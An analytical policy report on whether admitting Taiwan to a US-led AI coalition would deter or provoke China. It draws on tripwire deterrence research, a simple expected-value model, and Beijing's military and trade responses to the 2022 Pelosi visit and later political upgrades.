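The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of tripwires in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The roughly 7,000 American troops in West Berlin, part of an allied garrison of 12,000, could not have held the city against the Soviet army. Schelling's answer to what they could do was "Bluntly, they can die," and after that the United States would have no graceful way out of a war. Among the forms of AI coalition membership, only project sites and foreign staff in Taiwan would act as tripwires, because the others put no Americans in the path of an attack.

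*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) argues that small forces deter much less than Schelling thought. The defender's public may not demand revenge for the dead. Even if it would, an attacker might hope to win before reinforcements arrive and then dare the defender to reverse the result. The paper tests this argument on three cases.

In March 1949 North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there were up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin turned him down. By September most of the Americans had left, and North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained. American officials privately described the remaining troops as a "trip-wire". In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion after Kim assured him it would be over within days.

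The third case is Belgium in 1914, where Britain had stationed no troops. German generals considered whether Britain would fight, but they also cared a great deal about when its soldiers could arrive. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the plan to reach Paris through Belgium, wrote in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the English army was already there. Reiter and Poast conclude that a large British force in Belgium could have prevented the First World War.

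The Belgian conclusion is speculative, since nobody can test what would have happened otherwise in 1914. The Korean evidence is better because it includes records of what Stalin asked and was told, though the paper doesn't claim that the American withdrawal alone caused the war. Stalin also had political reasons to want a war by 1950, including keeping China from challenging his leadership of the communist world.

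The Korean War shows that an attacker can worry about American intervention and attack anyway. Stalin never stopped worrying about it, so he insisted on speed and secrecy, but the United States still intervened. If coalition membership convinced Beijing that the United States would probably fight for Taiwan, Beijing might give up on an attack, or it might plan a faster one.

West Berlin is weak evidence for tripwires. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade the city, even as a contingency, so the garrison may have had nothing to deter. Reiter and Poast also list American deaths that did not lead to wider war. In 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men. President Roosevelt did not retaliate, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. The United States eventually withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1983 and 1993.

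Some scholars still defend the older view. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, predicts that even a small force ties the defender's hands, because nationalism makes the loss of that force hard to accept.

Survey experiments can at least test the part about public opinion. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward showed 1,200 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They varied 15 features of the scenarios at random and measured how each affected support for American intervention. They reported these results in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018):

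| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | None | About +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | None | About +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | About +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Near-certain success | About −6 |
| Probable failure | Near-certain success | About −15 |
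| Several thousand US casualties | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties | Several hundred | About −17 |

The treaty result is the most relevant to an AI project. If a formal alliance moved support by only five points, a shared data centre would presumably move it by less. Any war over Taiwan would probably involve heavy American casualties and doubtful odds, the things that put respondents off.

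In that experiment, though, nobody had attacked the American troops. Musgrave and Ward tested the effect of such attacks in two further experiments, described in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, apparently more from a wish for revenge than from concern for America's reputation. Reiter and Poast cite an experiment by Michael Tomz in which the president threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. People disapproved more if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. So a tripwire may matter more when combined with a promise, and an American site in Taiwan would be most binding if a president had also vowed to protect it.

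Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, found that whether the local population wants an intervention also influences American opinion of it. Taiwan could ask for help whether or not it belonged to an AI project.

All this research is about soldiers. Engineers are civilians, so their deaths might cause more outrage, but they are also easier to send home. Even military personnel can leave in time. The United States withdrew its advisers from Ukraine just before Russia invaded in 2022, which Reiter discusses in the book's *Conclusions* (2025). Washington could also evacuate a data centre's staff if it saw an invasion coming, though Beijing would probably take this as a sign that the Americans did not intend to fight. Evacuating the staff before a sudden blockade would be harder.

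AI engineers would not be the first Americans in Taiwan who might serve as a tripwire. According to Reiter and Poast, the United States sent a small number of marines in 2018, ostensibly to protect diplomatic staff, but observers thought they could serve only as a tripwire.

### Something to lose

Unlike a sunk cost, a material stake is something the United States still has and would lose if Taiwan fell, so it gives Washington a direct reason to fight. Taiwan's chips are already such a stake. Templeman (2026), in *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, counts economic interests, geography and symbolism among four rationales that American administrations have given for supporting Taiwan since 1950. He wants Washington to tell both Beijing and Americans what vital interests it has there, so that its commitment is more credible. Admitting Taiwan to an AI project would be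 one way to do that.

Shared computing and funding could give the United States more to lose from an invasion of Taiwan than joint export controls, which would add only slightly to the loss, or a signed declaration, which would add nothing. If several governments had paid for a supercomputer that needed a new shipment of Taiwanese chips every year, an invasion would ruin their investment as well as America's chip supply. Shared model weights would also raise the stakes if a usable copy were kept in Taiwan, though deleting that copy would be much easier than fighting a war to protect it.

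A stake in Taiwan's chips can justify a war only up to a point. The fighting could destroy the factories no matter who won, in which case intervening would not save them. An allied project could also bring Taiwan into the coalition while reducing the material interest in defending it, if the project spent its money on chip factories in Japan, Germany and the United States. The Trump administration is already trying to reduce reliance on Taiwan in roughly this way with its target for domestic chip-making.

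### What the other partners expect

A state with many commitments has more to lose by abandoning one, because its other partners may wonder whether they are next. Reiter counts this among the standard arguments for why alliances bind. The argument applies to Taiwan now. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity*, which argues for supporting Taiwan without a commitment to war, concedes that a sudden change in the American position could make allies lose confidence in the United States.

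Membership could start adding to these expectations as soon as Taiwan signed a declaration, because other governments would have signed it too. The effect would depend on what those governments thought they had joined. India and Singapore have signed the Pax Silica Declaration without having mutual defence treaties with the United States, and it would be strange to conclude that the United States must now fight for them. If Taiwan signed the same declaration, Japan or Australia would have little reason to read more into its signature than into India's, unless Washington encouraged them to.

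Researchers disagree about how much military strength it takes to reassure an ally, a question behind Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg's *Trivial Tripwires* (2023). Words can also influence what allies expect. In an experiment with South Korean citizens, *Reassuring allies in times of crisis* (2025) found significant effects from diplomatic statements of support as well as from conventional and nuclear signals. Economic measures may count too. *Credibility in crises*, which reports a March 2022 experiment in Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, lists economic sanctions, diplomatic summits, troop deployments and public guarantees as four main American tools of reassurance.

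Those respondents already lived in countries with American defence treaties, and they were answering questions about crises. A diplomatic statement reminds a treaty ally of an existing promise. Taiwan has no such promise, so the same statement of support at an AI summit might reassure people there less, or might lead people to infer a promise that nobody made.

Expectations of US protection would probably grow once the coalition had joint rules and shared computing. By then partners would have changed their export laws and spent money on the assumption that Taiwan would keep supplying the project. If the United States let Beijing take the island, they would have a specific grievance, and Washington would find it harder to recruit members for its next coalition. The harm would be much smaller than that of breaking a defence treaty, and a president could well decide to accept it to avoid a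 war with China.

### Entrapment without a treaty

Once a partner expects protection, it may take more risks. *Dangerous allies* (Banka 2025) explains the resulting dilemma, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1984. An ally worries about both entrapment and abandonment, in which its partner fails to come to its aid. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other, because a firm promise makes the protected state bolder and a weak one leaves it afraid of being left alone. Washington tries to manage this dilemma through dual deterrence.

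Entrapment seems to be rare. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined every American military conflict over 65 years, during which the United States acquired more than 60 formal allies. He found only five in which an alliance might have drawn the United States in, and in each case it had other important reasons to act. He also found seven cases in which the United States broke a security commitment or kept an ally from attacking.

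However, two of Beckley's five cases are the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96. The first began before Washington and Taipei signed their treaty, and the second came 15 years after the treaty ended. His reassuring numbers are mostly about formal alliances, but Taiwan became a leading exception largely without one.

Informal ties might be riskier than a treaty because they have no text defining when they apply, and nobody can know in advance how far the commitment extends. The 1954 treaty, by contrast, did not cover Kinmen or Matsu, islands that Taipei holds within sight of the mainland, so Washington could point to the text if fighting broke out there.

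Britain became committed to defending the Ottoman Empire before it had a treaty obliging it to do so. In 1853, its government was prepared to fight only to keep Russia away from the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. But since the 1830s British politicians had spoken of upholding the empire's "integrity and independence", which sounded like a much broader commitment. When Russia occupied two Ottoman provinces, Britain sent a squadron to the entrance of the Dardanelles. The Ottomans demanded changes to a compromise that Britain supported, then declared war, and Britain moved its ships up to Istanbul. In November the Russian navy destroyed an Ottoman flotilla in the harbour at Sinope. The British press was furious that the fleet had stood by, and in January 1854 the government sent it into the Black Sea. Britain and the Ottomans did not sign an alliance until March.

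It is arguable whether the Ottomans planned this from the start, but Britain got into the Crimean War by small steps, each of which made the next harder to refuse. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a similar worry that American policy on Taiwan was drifting towards a stronger implied commitment to fight and that Beijing had noticed. Tiers of membership, like those Belfield borrows from the F-35 programme, would make this kind of drift easier, since Washington could move Taiwan up a tier every few years without ever deciding that it would fight.

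The comparison is limited because Britain's steps involved warships. A Taiwanese government that wanted to draw the United States into a war would gain little leverage from signing a declaration or voting on export controls. It would gain more once partners depended on it for shared computing, and most if American staff were working on the island. Entrapment is therefore a small risk before shared computing and funding begin, unless officials in Taipei mistake a low level of membership for a security guarantee.

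Taipei also has reasons to be careful. Banka found that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania mostly tried to avoid escalation in moments of tension, although critics often accuse them of provoking Russia under the cover of their NATO treaty guarantee. They were cautious largely because Russia is so much stronger than they are. The same would apply to Taiwan, where any war would be fought first. But Banka also cites a view that Taiwan could be a prime example of a small partner manipulating the United States into a war. Its importance to the chip supply would make it hard to abandon.

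### A worked example

Stronger American involvement could deter Beijing from attacking, but it could also make peace less attractive to Beijing. A small model with invented numbers shows how the two effects trade off.

Suppose that Beijing puts the probability that the United States fights at *q*. It gains *B* from an attack if the United States stays out, loses *C* if the United States fights, and values continued peace at *S*. It attacks if

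(1 − *q*)*B* − *qC* > *S*

The left side is the value of attacking, averaged over the two possible American responses. *S* includes whatever Beijing gets from not attacking, such as trade and the hope of unification without war. Let *B* = 100 and *C* = 200, and call the gap between the two sides the margin against attack.

| | *q* | *S* | Value of attacking | Margin against attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
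| Taiwan outside the project | 0.4 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Taiwan joins; peace is worth the same to Beijing | 0.5 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Taiwan joins; peace is worth slightly less | 0.5 | −10 | −50 | 40 |
| Taiwan joins; peace is worth much less | 0.5 | −40 | −50 | 10 |

In the third row, membership makes an attack less attractive overall, because the margin doubles from 20 to 40. In the last row, membership makes an attack more attractive overall, even though Beijing is just as convinced that the United States would fight.

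The value of attacking can also be written as *B* − *q*(*B* + *C*). Since *B* + *C* is 300 here, raising *q* by 0.1 lowers the value of attacking by 30. Membership makes Taiwan safer if *S* falls by less than 30 and less safe if it falls by more. If *S* fell by more than 50, Beijing would attack.

Membership might raise *q* by much less than 0.1. Suppose the increase were 0.03, borrowing the three points from Musgrave and Ward's survey, although public support for a war is not the same as its probability. The gain would be 9, and a fall of 10 in *S* would be enough to cancel it. Shallow membership that hardly changed Beijing's estimate of American intentions could still do harm if Beijing resented it as a political insult.

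*Coercion and Provocation* gives some reason to take that seriously. Threats often seem to strengthen a target's resolve, even though they should weaken it by raising the losses it expects, and the paper suggests reputation and honour as the explanation. In the model, provocation would lead Beijing to value peace less or victory more. *S* would also fall if Taipei felt safer and moved closer to declaring independence, or if Beijing decided that membership had ruled out peaceful unification. The last possibility resembles one of the Anti-Secession Law's conditions for using force.

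Membership could also change the other terms. If American staff or usable model weights in Taiwan made the island more valuable to seize, *B* would go up. At *q* = 0.5, raising *B* from 100 to 120 makes attacking more attractive by 10. Joint supply rules might have the opposite effect, deterring an attack without a security commitment. If members agreed in advance to cut off an attacker's chips, and Beijing would lose 15 from this whether or not the United States fought, the value of attacking would fall by 15 at any *q*.

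The model leaves out timing, which was the main concern of both Stalin in 1950 and the German planners before 1914. If Beijing thought it could win before American forces arrived, it would expect to lose much less than *C*. If it expected *q* to keep rising as Taiwan moved up the tiers, waiting would look worse each year, so even an announced path to deeper membership could lower *S* before Taiwan had received anything. How far *S* would fall depends on how much Beijing minds Taiwan's rising standing, and the best evidence of that is how it reacted to earlier rises.

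## What did Beijing do after the Pelosi visit and other political upgrades?

Beijing's strongest recent reaction to an *upgrade*, meaning any step that raises Taiwan's international standing, came in August 2022. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spent less than a day in Taipei. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), responded with a week of exercises around the island, and Chinese aircraft have routinely flown closer to it since. But most upgrades have drawn little more than complaints, and several of the largest exercises followed events that were not upgrades.

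### The week after Pelosi arrived

Pelosi had planned to go in the spring but caught COVID-19, so Beijing had months to prepare. On 28 July Xi Jinping warned President Biden by telephone of unspecified consequences if she went. He also indicated that he did not intend to go to war with the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in BizPac Review's *Sen. Markey to lead second Dem-led delegation to Taiwan* (2022).

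The same day, a Chinese drone flew over Dongyin, a fortified Taiwanese island near the mainland. It was the first Chinese drone to enter Taiwan's airspace, according to *Tracking the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2022), a day-by-day record by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. By 1 August the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for Taiwan, was on high alert. Both of China's aircraft carriers had left port, and Beijing had announced live-fire drills in the South China Sea. Pelosi's aircraft flew around the drills and approached Taipei from the east. CSIS thinks Beijing probably never considered shooting the plane down but may have wanted fighters to "escort" it.

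Soon after Pelosi landed on 2 August, the PLA announced exercises that it called "stern deterrence" against American escalation and a warning to "Taiwan independence" forces. It closed six areas of sea and air around Taiwan from noon on 4 August until noon on 7 August, and later added a seventh. One area was off Kaohsiung, whose port handled nearly 59% of the island's shipping in 2021, and another was near the ports that serve Taipei.

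On the afternoon of 4 August the PLA fired ballistic missiles into four of these areas. Japan's defence ministry tracked nine, and Dotson (2022), in *An Overview of Chinese Military Activity Near Taiwan in Early August 2022*, lists the path of each:

| Where the missiles landed | Number | Where the PLA launched them |
|---|---|---|
| North of Taiwan | 1 | Zhejiang province |
| Northeast of Taiwan | 1 | Fujian province |
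| South of Kaohsiung | 2 | Inland, possibly Jiangxi province |
| East of Taiwan, in Japan's exclusive economic zone | 5 | 1 from Zhejiang; 4 from Fujian, over Taiwan |

China and Taiwan both reported 11 missiles. Four crossed Taiwan at an altitude of more than 100 km, and Taiwan's government issued no air raid warning. These were the last four fired that day. Dotson doubts that the order was accidental, because these four combined the barrage's two most provocative features, flying over Taiwan and landing in waters where Japan has economic rights.

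The PLA also observed some limits. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 4 Taiwan* (2022) notes that no missile or warship entered Taiwan's territorial waters, although some of the closed areas extended into them. The exercises did not appear to include landing troops or boarding merchant ships, which an invasion or blockade would require. The missiles seemed to be a type best suited to land targets, so firing them was poor practice for sinking ships. The exercises therefore look more like an attempt to frighten people than a full rehearsal for war, though the PLA did practise parts of a blockade.

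Most of the aircraft flew into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a large area outside its airspace where Taiwan monitors approaching planes. From 2 to 8 August, an average of nearly 26 Chinese military aircraft a day entered the zone, compared with about three a day earlier in the year. The PLA kept exercising past the announced end date and declared the operation over on 10 August.

### Fruit, sand and cancelled talks

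Beijing also punished Taiwan through trade. It suspended imports from 35 makers of biscuits and pastries on 1 August, then stopped buying Taiwan's citrus fruit and two kinds of its fish, and halted exports of natural sand to the island. Taiwan uses sand for concrete, but the mainland supplied less than 2% of its sand imports in the first half of 2022, worth only $934,000, according to Firstpost's *Ban on sand exports, fruit and fish imports* (2022).

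China bought $122.5 billion of goods from Taiwan in the same six months, according to a Reuters *Factbox*. Integrated circuits were among the main items, and Beijing did not restrict them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sees a pattern of Beijing targeting small industries that depend heavily on Chinese buyers, which hurts Taiwan without hurting China. Some of the banned food came from areas that supported Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president. If Beijing wanted to punish Taiwan for joining an AI project, the industry most involved, semiconductors, would be among the most expensive for China to target.

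Beijing sanctioned Pelosi and her family (Wang, 2022, *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*). On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced eight measures against the United States. Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks: between theatre commanders, between defence policy officials, and on safety at sea. It also suspended climate change talks and cooperation on illegal immigration, criminal cases, transnational crime and narcotics.

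Cancelling the military talks removed channels for preventing accidents just as Chinese and Taiwanese warships were sailing close to each other. But the diplomatic measures were fairly easy to undo. Washington and Beijing resumed climate talks that November and agreed a year later to restore the military talks and work together on narcotics.

### The line that disappeared

The exercises had a more lasting effect on the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. An American general drew it in 1955 to keep the two air forces apart. Neither side formally accepted it, but both mostly kept to their own half. Crossings were rare until August 2022, when 302 Chinese military aircraft crossed the line, according to Thomas Shattuck's *Four Years Later* (Global Taiwan Institute, 2026). The total for 2025 was 1,500.

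Chinese fighters can reach Taiwan about ten minutes after crossing the median line, so frequent crossings leave Taipei less time to judge whether a flight is routine. The crossings made front pages around the world in 2022, but Shattuck observes that they are now hardly news.

Shattuck calls Pelosi's visit a pretext and argues that Beijing would have chosen some other event if she had stayed at home. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had denied in September 2020 that the median line in the Taiwan Strait existed, and another official repeated the denial in July 2022, before her trip. The white paper on Taiwan that Beijing published on 10 August also fits this view, since CSIS says officials had been working on it for some time. But the visit had been a possibility since the spring, so some of the military preparation could have been for the visit itself.

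### Eight large exercises

Several other exercises are close enough in scale to compare with August 2022. The earliest began after Lee Teng-hui visited Cornell University, his alma mater, in June 1995, becoming the first sitting Taiwanese president to visit the United States. The PLA fired six missiles into the sea near Taiwan that July and four more in March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election. Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups, and Lee won the election. The election explains the March launches better than the Cornell visit nine months earlier does, so even this classic case has at least two triggers.

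In April 2023 Tsai met Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor as Speaker, in California rather than Taipei. The PLA responded with its first exercise named Joint Sword. A large Chinese patrol ship had already set out to inspect vessels in the strait at 9 a.m. on 5 April, according to *Sounding the Bugle* (2026), the Takshashila Institution's compilation of Chinese statements. Given the time difference, this was hours before the meeting. Moving the meeting to California did not prevent a Chinese response, but it may have reduced it, since the PLA fired no missiles over Taiwan.

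The next two exercises followed events inside Taiwan: Lai Ching-te's inauguration as president in May 2024 and his National Day speech that October. In December 2024, Lai visited Taiwan's allies in the Pacific and stopped in Hawaii and Guam. China's forces then closed seven areas of airspace (Taipei Times, 2024) and deployed around 90 naval and coastguard vessels as far away as Japan's southern islands. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Tracker of China's military exercises around Taiwan* describes the deployment as reportedly Beijing's largest maritime operation since 1996. But Beijing never named or formally announced it, which is odd if the purpose was to punish Lai publicly.

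On 18 December 2025 the United States began selling Taiwan a record arms package of about $11 billion. Beijing promised forceful measures the next day, according to Reuters reports cited by Ali, Barros and colleagues in *Global Taiwan Brief Vol. 11, Issue 2*. Ten days later, Chinese ships and aircraft encircled Taiwan in an exercise called Justice Mission-2025. The PLA said it was testing rapid manoeuvre and "systemic containment", according to Caixin's *Chinese Military Launches ‘Combat-Readiness’ Patrols Around Taiwan* (2025). The PLA deployed 130 aircraft on the first day, according to Connell and Walberg's *Strait Snapshot, January 2026 Update* (2026).

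| Apparent trigger | Delay | Measures | Duration | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee visits Cornell, June 1995 | About six weeks | Ten missiles in two rounds; other manoeuvres | Over eight months, in stages | Little near Taiwan; the PLA still kept behind the median line |
| Pelosi visits Taipei, August 2022 | Hours | Seven closed areas; 9 or 11 missiles; trade bans; cancelled talks | About a week | Routine crossings of the median line |
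| Tsai meets McCarthy, April 2023 | Three days | Joint Sword; ship inspection patrol | Three days | Named exercises |
| Lai's inauguration, May 2024 | Three days | Joint Sword-2024A | Two days | A regular role for the coastguard |
| Lai's National Day speech, October 2024 | Four days | Joint Sword-2024B; 153 aircraft in a day | One day | None obvious |
| Lai stops in Hawaii and Guam, December 2024 | A few days | About 90 vessels; seven airspace closures | Three days | Operations over a wider area |
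| Lai calls China a "foreign hostile force", March 2025 | Under three weeks | Strait Thunder-2025A | Two days | None obvious |
| US arms package, December 2025 | 11 days | Justice Mission-2025; 130 aircraft in a day | Two days | None obvious |

Only four of the eight exercises followed an upgrade: the Cornell visit, the Pelosi visit, the McCarthy meeting and the Pacific stopovers. Each of these upgrades involved travel by a senior Taiwanese or American politician. Three other exercises followed a Taiwanese president's inauguration or speech, and the last followed an arms sale.

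The exercises since 2022 have mostly been short. Their lasting effects come from practices that Beijing introduced during an exercise and then continued, such as crossing the median line. Beijing did something similar without a large exercise in early 2024, when its coastguard used an accident involving Chinese fishermen near Kinmen as an occasion to start entering the island's restricted waters.

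### Upgrades that drew little force

According to Janes (2022), Pelosi was the highest-ranking American official to visit Taiwan since Newt Gingrich, who was also Speaker when he went in 1997. Beijing did not respond to his visit with anything like the exercises of 2022. Gingrich had been to Beijing first, which may have softened the insult. The PLA was also far weaker in 1997, and American carriers had been nearby only a year earlier. The difference in response therefore reflects what China could do as well as how offended it was.

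Visits by ordinary members of Congress are much more common. *The Decline of China and Taiwan Codels* (McCallum and Featherston, 2026) counts 74 congressional delegations to Taiwan between 2010 and 1 September 2026. Only Pelosi's (about 1.4%) led to an exercise on the scale of those in the table. Beijing responded to some others with smaller operations. *China Scrambles Fighter Jets as US Congressional Delegation Visits Taiwan* (Cho) reported that six Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence zone during a congressional visit in November 2021. At least six did so when Senator Bob Menendez visited in April 2022.

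A senator's rank does not guarantee a mild response from Beijing. When Senator Tammy Duckworth visited in May 2022, 30 Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone on the day she arrived, according to Taiwanese defence ministry figures in The Western Journal's *China Reacts to US Delegation's Surprise Taiwan Visit with Significant Military Move*. That was about ten times the daily average for the first seven months of the year, but the response was still far smaller than the week of missiles and closures that followed Pelosi's visit.

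Arms sales had rarely drawn a visible military response before December 2025. The Diplomat (2022) found that China had not responded to any of ten American sales with flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone (ADIZ). *Explaining the PLA's Record-Setting Air Incursions Into Taiwan's ADIZ* (The Diplomat, 2021) found no correlation between arms sales and flights. So either the record size of the December 2025 package changed Beijing's behaviour or the package was not the main reason for Justice Mission.

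Beijing sometimes punishes the government that upgrades ties with Taiwan rather than Taiwan itself. After Lithuania and Taiwan announced in 2021 that they would open offices in each other's capitals, Beijing put economic pressure on Lithuania. China and Lithuania re-established diplomatic relations in June 2026, at a level below ambassador. Shattuck counts this as Beijing backing down because Lithuania made no apparent concession on Taiwan, although its prime minister had by then called the Taiwanese office a mistake. Beijing also sanctioned New Zealand lawmakers for visiting Taiwan that June. Smaller members of an AI coalition might worry more about such retaliation than about military exercises in the strait.

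Beijing did respond with a show of force to one lower-level visit. When Keith Krach, then the State Department's under secretary for economic growth, flew to Taipei in September 2020, 22 Chinese aircraft crossed the median line over two days. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, now holds essentially the same post. If Helberg flew to Taipei to sign Taiwan up, Beijing could treat the trip as an official visit whatever the document said. A signing in Washington by a Taiwanese economics minister would avoid that particular provocation.

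### Was it luck?

To see whether upgrades cause exercises, it isn't enough to look for an upgrade before each exercise. There is nearly always one to find. By mid-August 2022 about ten congressional delegations had visited Taiwan that year, a State Department spokesman said in Taipei Times (2022), which is a rate of about 16 a year. Suppose that visits occurred at random and had nothing to do with exercises. The chance that at least one visit fell in the two weeks before any given exercise would be

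1 − *e*^(−16 × 14/365) ≈ 46%

If speeches, arms sales, stopovers and new laws also count as possible triggers, there might be 40 a year, and the chance rises to 78%. These figures are rough illustrations, since real events come in clusters, but they suggest that finding *some* event before an exercise is weak evidence that the event triggered it.

In December 2025, for example, the timing of Beijing's response fit four possible triggers. Besides the arms package, Washington launched Pax Silica with Taiwanese participation that month, and President Trump signed a law requiring regular reviews of the limits on official contact with Taiwan. Beijing was also in a dispute with Japan. The arms package seems the most likely trigger because Beijing threatened a response to it.

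The exercises that followed meetings with House Speakers are much harder to explain as coincidence, because there have been only three such meetings in nearly 30 years, with Gingrich, Pelosi and McCarthy. Beijing announced a large exercise within hours of Pelosi's arrival and began one three days after McCarthy met Tsai. From August 2022 to December 2025 it started seven large exercises in about 1,240 days, so a three-day period picked at random had less than a 2% chance of containing the start of one. It is therefore very unlikely that exercises followed both Speaker meetings since 2022 so closely by luck.

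Illness made Pelosi postpone her trip from spring to August, and the exercise came in August. If the training calendar alone had set the date, the exercise would not have moved with her trip. The postponement is also good evidence, then, that her arrival determined when the exercise happened, though it doesn't prove that the exercise would never have happened otherwise.

### Flights and the rising baseline

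Taiwan's defence ministry publishes daily counts of Chinese military aircraft, which make it possible to compare activity around an event with the usual level. The record is short. The ministry began publishing reports of flights into the zone only in September 2020, as Lewis (2023), in *2022 in ADIZ Violations*, explains. That was the month of Krach's visit, so the data cannot show how much activity increased because of him. The totals below come from FPRI's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and from Shattuck:

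| Year | Flights into the air defence zone | Crossings of the median line |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 972 | Few or none |
| 2022 | 1,738 | 565 |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 703 |
| 2024 | 2,002 by October | 1,472 |
| 2025 | – | 1,500 |

In 2022, about 90 Chinese military aircraft a month entered Taiwan's air defense identification zone before Pelosi's visit, slightly more than the 2021 average of 81. Nearly 450 entered in August, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *One Year Later* (2023). Activity fell after the August exercise, but the 2023 average of 142 a month was still more than 50 percent above the level before the visit. A gradual increase in training would not explain the August jump, though it could explain some of the difference between early 2022 and 2023.

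Crossings of the median line jumped more sharply, from almost none to hundreds in a month. Pelosi's visit can explain why they became routine in August 2022, but the annual number doubled again in 2024, when no Speaker visited. That increase needs another explanation, such as Beijing's hostility to Lai or a change in training.

Several analysts favour training as the explanation for China's military activity around Taiwan. Air University's *Less Politics, More Military* (2025) points to heavy activity in January 2025, including over the Lunar New Year, and urges analysts to pay more attention to routine operations. Tristan Tang, interviewed in TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?* (2025), thought that year's record activity was probably mainly because the PLA needed to train for a conflict over Taiwan. In an earlier example, China made 149 flights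 into Taiwan's air defence identification zone in the first four days of October 2021, during its National Day holiday.

The Global Taiwan Institute's *Assessing the Patterns of PLA Air Incursions into Taiwan’s ADIZ* (2021) takes the opposite view, that the PLA made its largest incursions in response to visits and other political developments. Both views can be partly right. Training needs could determine how often the PLA flies in an ordinary month, while political events affect which days are busiest.

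Even on the busiest days, though, the match is poor. In the weeks after Pelosi left, several more American politicians visited, and CSIS recorded the ministry's daily counts of Chinese aircraft around Taiwan:

| Dates in August 2022 | What was happening | Aircraft a day |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | No American delegation recorded | 29 |
| 15 | Senator Ed Markey's delegation in Taipei; PLA announces drills | 30 |
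| 18 | No American delegation recorded | 51 |
| 21–24 | Governor Eric Holcomb of Indiana visits, meeting chip companies | 12 to 20 |
| 26 | Senator Marsha Blackburn meets Tsai | 35 |
| 30–31 | Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona visits | 24, then 62 |

Daily aircraft counts are too noisy to show that a single modest upgrade affected PLA activity. The PLA presented its drills on 15 August as a response to Markey, but it flew only one more aircraft than it had two days earlier, and it can label flights a response even if they would have happened anyway. It flew 51 aircraft on 18 August, when there was no visit to respond to, although Washington and Taipei had just announced trade talks. The two governors had similar economic aims and only lower-level standing, yet the counts during their visits were very different.

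### A quieter year in the air

The PLA had held no exercise of comparable size in 2026 by the end of October. The busiest day was 12 February, with 42 aircraft, compared with 130 on the first day of Justice Mission. *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), a monthly record by the Taiwan Security Monitor at George Mason University, counts 2,264 Chinese military flights around Taiwan in the first ten months, about half the 4,569 in the same period of 2025. Every month had fewer flights than the same month a year earlier.

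Several events could have triggered a PLA exercise. In January Taiwan signed its joint statement on Pax Silica's principles, and in July Duckworth returned with state officials from Illinois. On 10 October Lai gave his National Day speech. The PLA had followed his 2024 speech with an exercise involving 153 aircraft in a day. This time three Chinese government bodies criticised the speech, but the PLA held no named exercise. It flew patrols on 9 and 14 October, though the first began the morning before Lai spoke.

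One explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect its relations with Washington. Xi was in the United States on a state visit from 23 to 25 September, and Taiwan recorded only 15 flights between 24 and 28 September, after 82 in four days the week before. Connell infers that the PLA applies pressure before high-level diplomacy and pauses during it. But President Trump also met Xi in May, the busiest month of the year, with 274 flights. Protecting relations with Washington might explain the quiet week in September, but not every change in the number of flights.

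Beijing also shifted pressure from the air to the sea. Taiwan recorded 165 sightings of Chinese coastguard and other government ships in October, compared with no more than 46 in any month from January to May. The increase began in June, after Japan and the Philippines announced talks on their maritime boundary. Beijing objected that the area lay east of "China's Taiwan island" and sent coastguard patrols there. Dotson, Campagnola and colleagues describe the boundary talks as another pretext for China to operate near Taiwan in *Global Taiwan Brief Vol. 11, Issue 13*.

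That episode had nothing to do with a rise in Taiwan's standing, and Taipei itself had reservations about the talks. Beijing can therefore find a reason to increase pressure even when Taiwan has gained nothing, so it is hard for Taipei to protect itself by turning down a political upgrade.

Headlines in October and November described a surge of Chinese military activity in the western Pacific. According to Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, it was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. Anyone who counted it as a single exercise could easily have attributed it to a political upgrade.

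The risk of letting Taiwan into an AI project depends partly on whether political upgrades cause Chinese military exercises or only give Beijing a pretext for them. If membership caused an exercise that would not otherwise have happened, Taiwan could avoid it by staying out. If Beijing had already planned the exercise and was waiting for an occasion, staying out would only delay it, perhaps by a few months. The record partly supports both explanations. A Speaker's visit affected when Beijing acted and probably how dramatically, but flights rose in years without such a visit and fell in 2026 while smaller upgrades continued. A low-key signing by a minister would resemble the visits that drew few aircraft or none, while a ceremony in Taipei attended by a president or Speaker would resemble Pelosi's visit in August 2022, however modest the agreement.

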